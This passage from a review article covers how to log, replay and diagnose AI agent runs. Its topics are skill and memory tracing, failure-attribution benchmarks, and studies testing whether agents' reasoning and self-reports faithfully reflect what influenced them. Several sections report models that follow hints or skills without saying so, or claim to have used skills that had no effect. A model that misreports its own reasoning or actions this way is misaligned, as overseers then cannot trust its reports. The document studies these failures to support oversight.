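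Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that Zep can show who verified a result, but not that the verification was right. Skills compiled from a stronger model's runs raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 points on the same tasks. This is evidence that the skills are useful, but the experiments did not test whether the citations help anyone explain a failure.

### Why today's version may not explain last month's action

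Suppose the developers correct *clean-dates* on 1 December so that it checks the whole column, and a customer then disputes the totals from a November run. Anyone who reads the current skill will conclude that the agent ignored its instructions, when it may have followed the old ones exactly. Jiang and colleagues include versioning in the storage stage of a skill's life, but the log of each run must also identify the version that the agent used. One way is to save a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the skill's text. Chalef and colleagues froze the whole skill library in a file and recorded its hash before testing the agents.

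A skill's position in search results can change even if its text does not. Zep multiplies the score for matching words by a weight,

w = (k · n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t),

where n is the number of separate successful attempts behind the skill (an attempt and its retries count once), t is the number of later uses with a verified result, s is how many of those succeeded, and k sets how much the original evidence counts. If k is 4 and one attempt supports the skill, the weight starts at 0.5. After six verified failures it is 0.2, and after six successes it would be 0.8. An investigator who repeats a search from last month may therefore get a different ranking from an identical library, which is why the log should include the original scores.

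A skill can also become wrong without being edited, if what it describes changes. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) studies skills about software repositories and records the source files behind each claim in a skill. When a file changes, developers can find the claims that may now be wrong.

### Tracing errors in stored memory

Stored facts raise the same difficulty. An agent can save a user's preference correctly, overwrite it in a later session and give a wrong answer weeks afterwards. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can find the original fault in a record of the whole history.

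Researchers added logging code to four memory systems and built graphs that connect each operation to the items it read and wrote. The systems made 1,514 errors on questions about long conversations. Annotators from the research team produced a benchmark of 160 cases and identified the earliest decisive fault in each. This is the first faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer, assuming everything after it worked properly.

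The main method, also called MemTrace, searches the original messages using the question and its correct answer. A language model then follows the most relevant messages forward through the graph, inspecting the earliest operations first, until it finds one that looks faulty. A variant, MemTrace-OBS, removes the links and lets the model search descriptions of the operations by keyword. The researchers compared both with giving the model a flat log to read. The results with GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two models they tried, were:

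| Method | Correct type of error | Exact faulty operation | Average tokens per case | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a flat log | 52% | 19% | 1.17 million | 0.9 minutes |
| Searching operations (MemTrace-OBS) | 54% | 46% | 0.30 million | 1.0 minutes |
| Following links (MemTrace) | 54% | 38% | 1.88 million | 4.1 minutes |

Structured records clearly helped GPT-5.4 find the exact operation, but following links was not always the best way to use them. On Mem0, a system that rewrites its stored facts, following links did slightly better than searching (59% against 55%). On EverMemOS, where many faults occur late in the process, it did much worse (8% against 35%). With GPT-4.1 mini, no method found the exact operation in more than about 14% of cases. MemTrace starts from the correct answer, which an investigator may not have.

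Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues used MemTrace's diagnoses to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and Mem0's score on one set of questions rose from 59.1% to 66.7% after three rounds of rewriting. When they rewrote prompts without the diagnoses, the score fell to 44.7%.

Skill libraries seem to have no equivalent benchmark. Researchers could build one by planting a faulty edit in a skill's history, running the agent on later tasks, and checking whether each method identifies the edit. They would then know the right answer without relying on annotators' judgement. MemTrace follows content from a message to an answer, but a skill description may change an agent's behaviour without any of its content appearing in the result, so a benchmark for skills would need to include such cases.

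### Replay and its limits

A developer can use replay to test whether the choice of month-first depended on the twenty-row rule. Replay means restarting a run from a saved point, usually with one thing changed. Here, the developer would restore the context from just before the choice, delete the rule and ask the model again. Because the model's choices vary by chance, the developer would need to compare repeated runs with and without the rule.

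The comparison also requires the same model. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it or change how it runs, and its customers cannot keep a copy. If a developer deletes the rule and compares the result with last month's log, the difference may come from the rule or from a change to the model. To avoid this problem, Chalef and colleagues ran their agents with and without skills at the same time. A developer can do the same with the rule, but the result will describe today's model, not last month's. Developers who need to explain old runs therefore have a reason to prefer models they can download and store.

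The environment changes too. A replay can use recorded tool results in its place, but only until the agent makes a call that it did not make the first time. If the replayed agent chooses day-first, the log contains no result for that setting, and the harness must run the script on a saved copy of the sheet. A spreadsheet is easy to copy, but a website's stock levels or a customer's inbox may be impossible to copy. Actions that affect other people, such as sending an invoice, should not be repeated just to explain the original run.

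The resources needed for replay also limit its use. Wang and colleagues count one replay for every possible dependence, plus any repeats to allow for chance. Deng and colleagues judged that replaying everything after a fault in a long history would take too many resources. They also note that replay can mislead, because a later step may fail even after someone corrects the original fault.

### Privacy, storage and the law

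A complete context can be large, but most of it repeats from one step to the next. Suppose it grows evenly to 200 kilobytes over a forty-step run. Saving the whole context at every step would take about 4 megabytes, while saving only the new text would take 200 kilobytes. The harness can rebuild each context from the new text, provided it also logs whatever it removed or summarised. Long-lived memory needs more space, and the traces in *MemTrace* run to tens of megabytes.

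Privacy is a harder problem because the record may contain passwords, customers' names and confidential documents. Deng and colleagues used only artificial conversations. For real conversations, they recommend consent, restricted access, secure storage and, where possible, anonymisation. When somebody deletes an event from Zep, the service immediately withdraws every skill that cites it and schedules a repair. This stops agents from finding a procedure based on deleted data, but it can also destroy the evidence needed to explain an earlier action. A saved hash cannot restore that evidence, though it can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine.

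An outside auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. Wang and colleagues found no protection against tampering in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed. They suggest it may be enough to sign the structure of a trace, which would reveal deleted or reordered steps without disclosing their contents.

The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. This right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the explanation must include the system's role and the main elements of the decision.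 *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the main deadline for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. The wholesaler's spreadsheet agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would.

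## Finding where a run went wrong from its record

A good record lets an investigator look for the point where a run went wrong. One way is to score many runs against a set of rules and compare the failures with the successes. Another is to read a single failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. Language models now do much of this reading, so both approaches depend on how well they do it.

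### Scoring runs against rules

Researchers call a set of such rules a rubric. The procedure has four steps:

1. Reconstruct each trajectory from the log, keeping the actions, tool calls and results in order and adding nothing that the log lacks.
2. Write rules for how the agent should behave, each of which a reader can mark as kept or broken. A rule for the spreadsheet agent might be "Before converting a column, check the chosen format against every value in it."
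3. Have a person or a model mark the broken rules in each run, without telling them whether the run succeeded.
4. Compare how often failed and successful runs broke each rule.

Hiding the outcome matters because a reader who knows that a run failed may look harder for faults. It is only partly effective, because the trajectory can reveal the outcome, for example by ending in an error message.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues followed this procedure in *From Features to Actions*, where the resulting marks also serve as the reliability check in the Minimal Explanation Packet. They used two benchmarks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. In AssistantBench, an agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks that required browsing the web. A third OpenAI model, GPT-5, read every trajectory and marked six rules. The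 results for TAU-bench Airline were:

| Rule | Failed runs that broke it | Successful runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a consistent picture of the situation (state tracking) | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Act in line with the user's goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Follow a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Notice errors and recover from them | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Choose the right tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Call tools with valid inputs | 31.6% | 45.2% |

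The gap is widest for state tracking. An agent breaks this rule if, for example, it keeps working from a booking's old details after the booking has changed. Runs that kept the rule succeeded 73.5% of the time and runs that broke it 37.5%, a difference of 36 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives this as a 49% fall in the probability of success, which is a relative figure.

The counts behind these figures are inconsistent. The percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures (6/31 is 19.4% and 10/19 is 52.6%), but the paper's table of overall results gives 28 successes and 22 failures, which cannot produce those percentages. If three runs counted as successes should have been counted as failures, the corrected rates could range from 45% of failures against 21% of successes to 59% against 11%, so the gap would remain but its size is uncertain. Even with the original counts, an exact test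 gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is not significant after correction for testing six rules.

The gap also doesn't show that losing track caused the failures. A difficult task could make an agent lose track and, separately, make it fail. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supports conclusions about correlation, and they report no check of GPT-5's marks against human ones. Successful runs called tools with invalid inputs more often than failed runs did, so a broken rule can be misleading on its own. The researchers suggest that the agents in successful runs may have been attempting more complex tool use and recovering from minor mistakes.

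The AssistantBench runs are very weak evidence about what separates success from failure, because the agent succeeded on only two of the 33 tasks (6%, although the paper prints an accuracy of 17.39%). The agent chose a wrong tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither of the successful ones, and the paper calls such errors "hard blockers". But even if wrong tool choices were unrelated to the outcome, there would be a 29% chance that neither successful run contained one. Both successful runs also broke the rule about acting in line with the user's goal, but two runs are too few to conclude that breaking it is necessary for success.

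The paper also compares rule-based scoring with SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success on TAU-bench Airline from the six marks, then applied SHAP to it. The user's goal received the most weight, followed by state tracking and valid inputs. Because these weights explain the regression's predictions rather than o4-mini's actions, the experiment doesn't test whether attribution methods can explain an agent's choices. Other attribution methods work on individual actions, including those in successful runs.

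### Visible errors, decisive errors and correlates

Each mark in this study covers a whole run, so the comparison does not locate the fault within it. Failure attribution is the task of naming the step responsible for a failure and, in a team of agents, the agent that took it. An investigator has to keep three things apart:

| | Meaning | In the spreadsheet run |
|---|---|---|
| First visible error | The first step whose result looks wrong to a reader | The conversion, after which orders that were in date order jump between months |
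| Decisive error | The earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success | The choice of month-first |
| Correlate | Anything more common in failed runs, whether or not it contributes to failure | Opening *clean-dates*, if the agent opens it mostly for messy sheets that are harder anyway |

The most obvious error in a run often comes well after the one that made it fail. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a browsing agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the later steps trying and failing to recover. A method that scores each step separately may pick one of those attempts as the decisive error, because they look worse than a plausible click. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination.

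Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a formal definition of the decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same trajectory with a correct action in place of the mistake at step t. The decisive error is at step

t\* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

Under this definition, the steps before t stay the same and the actions after t are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make almost any early mistake decisive, since a run that continues correctly will usually succeed. In practice, annotators read the log and judge which mistakes were serious enough to make the run fail.

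Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it pass, they blame the checker, because the run was recoverable until then. If the wholesaler's harness included a checker that approved the wrong monthly totals, Chen and colleagues would blame that checker, while Zhang, Yin and colleagues would blame the choice of month-first. Both answers are useful to a developer, who could fix either step, but only one would count as correct in an accuracy score.

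### How accurately models find the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed team of five agents, and its 58 failed runs have 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

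The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent (53.5% correct). Reading one step at a time was best for naming the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. Both step figures are averages over short and long runs, with and without GPT-4o being given the correct answer to the question. For runs of more than 90 steps, all three methods were close to 0%.

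Aggregate results were more useful. Across the Magentic-One runs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer could therefore learn which agent to improve first, even if the diagnosis of any given run was probably wrong.

Newer models are considerably better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the short runs, at 52%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on the long runs, at 39%. The percentages imply only 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8 got 11 right, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 got 10 each. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs.

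Other researchers have tried to help the model that reads the log. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, which first learns what the steps of successful runs look like. In a failed run, it picks out the 20% of steps that fit this pattern worst and passes them, along with the steps directly connected to them, to a model that makes the final judgement. Adding DuoTrace raised the step accuracy of six judging methods by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The best combination, DuoTrace with a method called CORRECT, identified the right step in 50% of the 184 runs and the right agent in 72%.

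Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues designed their own method, SOAP, to counter downstream contamination. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, processes the log, and SOAP uses the model's internal activity to give each step i a score Sᵢ for how unusual it is compared with steps from other failed runs. It then calculates

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ,

where Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly the model's attention links each of them to step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the browsing example, the failed recovery attempts would score highly, and their links to the wrong click would raise the click's score too. SOAP needs no labels to calculate the scores, although the researchers used some labelled runs to choose settings such as γ.

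| Method | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| Best recent model, prompted directly | 52% | 39% |
| SOAP | 48% | 34% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 59% | 31% |
| FAMAS | 24% | 41% |

FAMAS, a 2025 method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues included for comparison, scored highest on long runs. It repeats the task many times and looks for actions associated with failure, so it needs much more than the record of a single run.

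Small differences in this table mean little, because the researchers used different subsets of the runs and different models. CORRECT on its own scored 52% on short runs and 21% on long ones in the DuoTrace experiments, but only 29% and 3% when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran it with a smaller model. But even the best methods identify the wrong step in more than half of the long runs.

A model's internal activity may also contain information about the faulty step that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models as they processed the logs. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier identified the faulty step in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples that the prompted model was not given.

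### What a fuller record adds

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judged that this omission made it impossible to attribute the failure reliably in at least 21% of the 184 cases. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete records and a working copy of each system. One of its three systems is SWE-Agent, a single coding agent, which makes the benchmark more relevant to agents like the one that works on spreadsheets.

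The study's main method let a model search the record for the parts it needed. With the full record, the model found the decisive step in 30% of runs. Accuracy fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% when the model also lacked the description of the system. This supports the advice to log the exact context at each step. In the best-performing setup, the model could also restart the run from a suspected step and test a correction, but accuracy rose only to 33%. Naming the responsible agent was easier, with accuracy of 66% using the full record and 67% with reruns.

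*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) simplifies the record instead of adding to it. Its system, AgentScope, turns each trajectory into a more abstract graph, checks the graph against behavioural rules, and selects the violation that best explains the failure. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods on Who&When. The method combines rule-based scoring with failure attribution, and gives a developer a named rule to inspect as well as a step number.

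### When experts disagree about the step

Low accuracy is partly due to the reference labels, because experts often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to read 289 runs independently and mark every step that contributed to failure. Of the marked steps, 56% were marked by only one expert and 16% by all three. Some of the disagreement came from different views of the right strategy. If an agent starts by writing code when it could have searched the web, one expert may call that the mistake while another finds it reasonable and blames a later step.

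Earlier work underestimated language models by accepting only one answer, according to In and colleagues. They ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often it named them, then compared this ranking with one based on the experts' marks. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model's top-ranked steps were those most experts marked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and a random ranking scored 0.13. Combining answers from different companies' models raised the score to about 0.5.

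This shows that models can suggest sensible places to look, but not that they can find the decisive error, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked instead of choosing one. A strict expert and a lenient one would mark different steps even if they agreed on the main mistake. Chen and colleagues, who asked for one decisive step, found moderate to substantial agreement before discussion (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For a developer, a short list of suspect steps with reasons is probably more useful than a single answer, but a list isn't enough to decide who is responsible for a loss.

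### Whether a diagnosis helps people

Reading a full trace is hard for people too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who read the usual detailed trace missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In practice, many people don't read the whole trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb.

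Some studies have tested whether a diagnosis helps people understand a failure or repair an agent. None asked people to predict what the agent would do on a new task, which would better test whether they understood the agent. Even scoring a diagnosis is difficult. *DiLLS* (2026), which describes a tool for summarising agents' behaviour, had no answer key for its participants' diagnoses and did not have them test their proposed fixes.

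*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) measured how often people could identify the cause of a coding agent's failure. Ten technical and ten non-technical participants each examined three failures, one from the raw trace, one with the help of a chatbot of their choice, and one with a structured report containing a diagram, an explanation and suggested fixes. Technical participants identified the cause 42% of the time with the raw trace, 68% with the chatbot and 89% with the report. Non-technical participants did so 18%, 52% and 76% of the time, respectively.

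Those differences are large, but the evidence is weak. Each person saw only one failure per format, and participants may have scored well by repeating the cause given in the report. The failures were also unusual. Eighteen of the 32 in the collection happened because the agent reached its attempt limit, which Joshi had set as low as one. The paper is also inconsistent about the rest. A table lists one planning failure, but a later passage classes 43.8% of the failures as planning failures.

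A more practical test of a diagnosis is whether it helps people build a better agent. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, describes a system that looks for patterns across many runs. Some copies of a language model read a sample of runs and propose patterns, and others test each pattern against every run. Twelve professional engineers had 90 minutes to improve a spreadsheet agent that solved 27.0% of its test tasks. The agents solved an average of 57.4% after changes by the six engineers who received this system's report, compared with 43.2% for the six who received a report from a simpler system. On a second benchmark of long professional tasks, with eight engineers per group, the original agent solved 19.4%. The agents solved 20.5% in the group with this system's report and 18.4% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

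All the engineers had a report, so the study can't show how much they would have achieved without one. A separate experiment made that comparison, with Claude Code doing the repairs over several rounds. The original spreadsheet agent solved 41% to 44% of the test tasks. Claude Code raised this to 78% with neither a report nor past runs to read, and to 84% with reports from the Insights Generator, so most of the improvement required no diagnosis. The result is an average of two trials, and in one of them the reports made no difference.

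Manglik and colleagues also asked twelve experts to rate the individual findings in one report from each system. The experts barely agreed with one another, and their average ratings for the two reports were almost identical, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, despite the 14-point difference in the engineers' results.

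## Testing what an agent says about its own skill use

A developer who wants to know whether *clean-dates* influenced a run can also ask the agent, or read the reasoning it wrote before it acted. The agent's answer and its written reasoning are both self-reports and can leave out things that affected the action.

### What visible reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it after changing its answer to match. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave multiple-choice questions with misleading hints to 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. In more than half of these, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither acknowledged it.

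Agents get much of their information from tools, and their reasoning seems less complete about what tools return than about what users write. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as emails that suggest the user's politics. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When it came from a tool, every model was less likely to state in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer to the user. Answers that followed the preference without any such statement were 3 to 21 percentage points more common.

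An agent usually reads a skill's body through a tool call, so skills may have the same problem, although Gema and colleagues tested preferences, not procedures. Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source was not a reliable remedy, since it narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less complete about the user's message.

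Asking the model afterwards has similar limits. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into the reasoning of three open models, such as an instruction to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The models had almost always included the item before the insertion, but left it out in 56% to 93% of runs afterwards. When asked why, they gave the inserted reason 14%, 35% and 71% of the time. When that reason was hatred of humans, they gave it only 1% to 18% of the time. These rates seem to include runs in which the item stayed on the list, so the models may have disclosed the reason more often when their answers changed.

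An agent's reasoning can be incomplete and still drive what the agent does. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to move files, some of which were locked, and the history included an announcement that a lock had changed. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 37 cases and the locked one in 4. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for the opposite situation, it moved the unlocked file in 4 cases and the locked one in 39. A second model showed the same reversal on a smaller scale.

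### Comparing claims with effects

Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, apply this kind of test to skills. Their procedure, called BACKTRACE, has four steps:

1. Give the model a problem without a skill and record its answer.
2. Give it the same problem with the text of a skill in the prompt, and record that answer.
3. In a separate message, show the model the skill's name and ask which skills it used and which it did not. The message forbids it to solve the problem again.
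4. Compare the two answers. The model, the rest of the prompt and the settings are the same, so a different answer counts as reliance on the skill.

The question comes last because asking it earlier could change the answer. As a check, Hu and colleagues also had the models answer and name their skills in a single reply. When given the correct skill, the models claimed to have used it in 98% to 100% of these replies, so asking afterwards did not cause the high rate of claims.

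Each problem falls into one of four cases. The table gives invented counts for two agents that each convert 100 date columns with *clean-dates*. For each agent, the skill changes 30 of the 100 results.

| Case | Name in the paper | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: used and claimed | Faithful explicit use | 10 | 30 |
| b: used but unclaimed | Silent uptake | 20 | 0 |
| c: claimed but without effect | Performative use | 5 | 70 |
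| d: neither | Correct rejection | 65 | 0 |

"Used" here means only that the result changed. Hu and colleagues summarise the agreement between claims and changes with a fidelity score,

2a / (2a + b + c),

which is 1 if the agent claims the skill exactly when it changed the result, and 0 if the two never coincide. Agent A scores 20/45, or 0.44, and Agent B scores 60/130, or 0.46.

Agent B gets the higher score even though it claims the skill every time, so its claims don't help identify which results depended on the skill. Agent A's claims are right two times in three. For any agent that always claims a skill, b is zero and the score becomes 2R/(1 + R), where R is the share of results that changed. A low score may then mean only that the skill rarely changed the result. Hu and colleagues give this formula and point out that 58 of their 108 combinations of model and condition included some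 unclaimed use.

### Swapping the name and the content

The test uses 300 logic problems and 283 problems from mathematics competitions. The logic problems use invented words, as in "Alex is a numpus" and "every numpus is a lorpusoid". The model must reason through 2 to 10 steps to decide whether a statement such as "Alex is loud" is true or false. Each logic problem also contains false trails that lead to the opposite answer.

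Twelve models did the logic problems. Six were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (three Qwen2.5 and three DeepSeek-R1), and six were the nano and mini versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Six of the twelve also did the mathematics.

The main logic skill, Forward Chaining, tells the model to start from the known facts and apply each rule in one direction only. Hu and colleagues compared the run without a skill with six others:

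| Condition | Name the model sees | Procedure the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Forward Chaining | Forward chaining |
| Paraphrase | Forward Chaining | The same procedure in other words |
| Misleading | Forward Chaining | The same procedure, plus permission to apply rules backwards |
| Name swap | Contradiction Checking | Forward chaining |
| Content swap | Forward Chaining | Contradiction checking |
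| Irrelevant | Problem Formalization | A complete procedure for a different kind of problem |

The two swaps separate the effect of a skill's label from that of its instructions. If the label matters, the benefit should disappear when the name changes and survive when the procedure changes. If the instructions matter, the reverse should happen. In these three models, it was clearly the instructions:

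| Model | Accuracy, no skill | Correct skill | Name swap | Content swap | Claimed use after content swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% | 81% | 79% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39% | 88% | 82% | 46% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 74% | 73% | 58% | 97% |

The general conclusion that effects depend on a skill's content rather than its name rests heavily on the two GPT-5.4 models. For the other nine, the correct skill changed accuracy by at most five percentage points, so swapping it could remove little benefit. The GPT-5.4 models were also unusual in doing much worse than a coin toss without a skill, perhaps because they followed the false trails.

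The last column shows that claims of using the skill did not fall as much as the benefit did. But the model could not have detected that the procedure under the heading was the wrong one, so when it said it had used Forward Chaining, it was correctly repeating the name it had been given.

### Near-constant claims

When given the correct skill, the twelve models claimed to have used it on 97% to 100% of the logic problems. The skill changed between 1% of answers (GPT-5-mini) and 56% (the two GPT-5.4 models). In mathematics, the six models claimed to have used the skill on 87% to 100% of problems, but it changed 7% to 20% of answers.

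The highest fidelity score in mathematics was 0.43, from GPT-5.4-nano with the irrelevant skill. The highest with the correct skill was 0.33. These low scores are largely what the formula predicts when a model makes nearly the same claim every time. For example, the correct skill changed 15% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, so the formula predicts 2 × 0.15/1.15, or 0.26, which matches the model's actual score.

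A model's claims about using a skill were also a poor guide to whether the skill helped or which of its instructions the model followed. The misleading skill lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on logic from 100% to 81%, and the model claimed to have used it throughout. Most other models did about as well with the misleading skill as with the correct one, which suggests they ignored the bad instruction. They still claimed to have used the skill just as often.

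Some models were more selective about the irrelevant skill. On logic problems, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-5-mini never claimed to have used it, GPT-4.1-mini claimed it 9% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini claimed it every time. So some models' claims reflect whether a skill suits the task, even though those claims don't identify which answers depended on the skill.

### Whether an ineffective skill was really unused

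Hu and colleagues conclude that the skill use agents report differs systematically from the influence that experiments measure. The gap exists, but it does not show that the agents' claims are false, because the models were asked which skills they used, whereas the experiments measure whether the answer would have been different without the skill.

Suppose the spreadsheet agent follows the twenty-row rule in *clean-dates* step by step and reads the dates month-first, as it would have done without the skill. If it then says that it used *clean-dates*, most people would call that true, but BACKTRACE would count it as a claim without effect.

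In one control, Hu and colleagues gave the models 200 easier logic problems without false trails. Eight models answered every problem correctly both with and without the skill, so it could not have changed any answers, but they still claimed to have used it. They may well have followed its procedure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer does not rule out an effect on the model's internal processing, or the use of a similar procedure learned in training. True-or-false answers make the skill's effect harder to detect, because a model can change its whole line of reasoning and still give the same answer.

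An agent's denial that it used a skill is just as hard to judge. On one logic problem, Qwen2.5-14B answered "false" without a skill and "true", the correct answer, when given the irrelevant Problem Formalization skill. It listed the skill as unused, and Hu and colleagues classify the case as silent uptake. But the skill's procedure was for a different kind of problem, and almost any extra text might have changed the model's answer.

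The full results suggest that this happened often. Excluding the two GPT-5.4 models, the correct skill changed an average of 24% of the logic answers and the irrelevant skill changed 26%. In mathematics, both changed about 13%. For most of the models, the measured reliance could therefore largely be sensitivity to any change in the prompt. For the GPT-5.4 models, by contrast, the correct skill changed 56% of the logic answers and the irrelevant one only 10%.

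The fidelity score can also be lower when an agent's statements agree more often with its measured reliance, because an agent that never claims to use a skill cannot score above zero. With the irrelevant skill, Qwen2.5-14B denied using it on every mathematics problem and scored 0, even though its denials disagreed with the measured reliance only 18% of the time. With the correct skill, its claims disagreed 83% of the time, but it scored 0.26.

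Hu and colleagues ran each condition once, mostly with settings that remove randomness from the model's word choice. These settings make identical runs more alike, but small changes in the prompt can still alter the answer.

### Better questions and clearer signs of use

One improvement is to ask the agent the question that the experiment can answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether a specific edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. They sample 30 responses to each version of the prompt. An edit counts as having an effect if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changes the rate by at most 15. Excluding the cases in between makes it much less likely that chance decides the label. Models trained on such questions became substantially better at predicting whether removing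 a planted hint would change their answers, although their training included no hints of that kind. A developer could likewise ask the spreadsheet agent, "If *clean-dates* were removed, would you still read these dates month-first?"

Ordinary training may not bring the same improvement. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found no measurable change in the faithfulness of search agents' citations after training that rewarded correct answers. That training did not penalize citing the wrong passage, and a reward for correct totals would likewise not penalize crediting the wrong skill.

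*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that, even without special training, models' explanations of their own behaviour help observer models predict, on average, what they will do. But about 7% of explanations from the leading models were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and causing the deaths of four women by acting. It chose to do nothing and explained that it would not act when the numbers were equal, but it did act when the researchers swapped the sexes.

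An investigator can also look for signs of a skill in the steps an agent takes, as well as in its answer. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) describes a skill that teaches agents that the command-line program *huggingface-cli* is now called *hf*. The agent reliably used the old name without the skill and switched to the new one with it. An investigator can see that change even if the agent completes the task both times. A developer could test *clean-dates* this way by adding a harmless instruction to do something no agent would do by habit, such as giving the converted column an unusual name.

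The steps can also show that a claim of use is false. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, asked poker-playing agents to write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule for combining the two, and their decision. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance at 42%, put the pot odds at 16.7%, and restated the rule, which was to raise if its chance exceeded the pot odds by more than 5 points, but then decided to call. The same kind of contradiction appeared in 218 of 1,928 decisions. If the agent claimed to have followed the rule in those cases, the claim would be false regardless of what the agent would have done without the rule.

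### Detectors that read only one run

Running every task twice, with and without the skill, takes extra time and money, so Hu and colleagues tested whether a single run could show if the agent had relied on the skill. They compared four signals on 3,600 logic runs. Removing the skill changed the answer in 34% of these runs, so if a detector flagged runs at random, about 34% of its flags would be correct.

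| Signal | Runs flagged | Flagged runs with reliance (precision) | Runs with reliance that it flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model claims to have used the skill | 95% | 32% | 90% |
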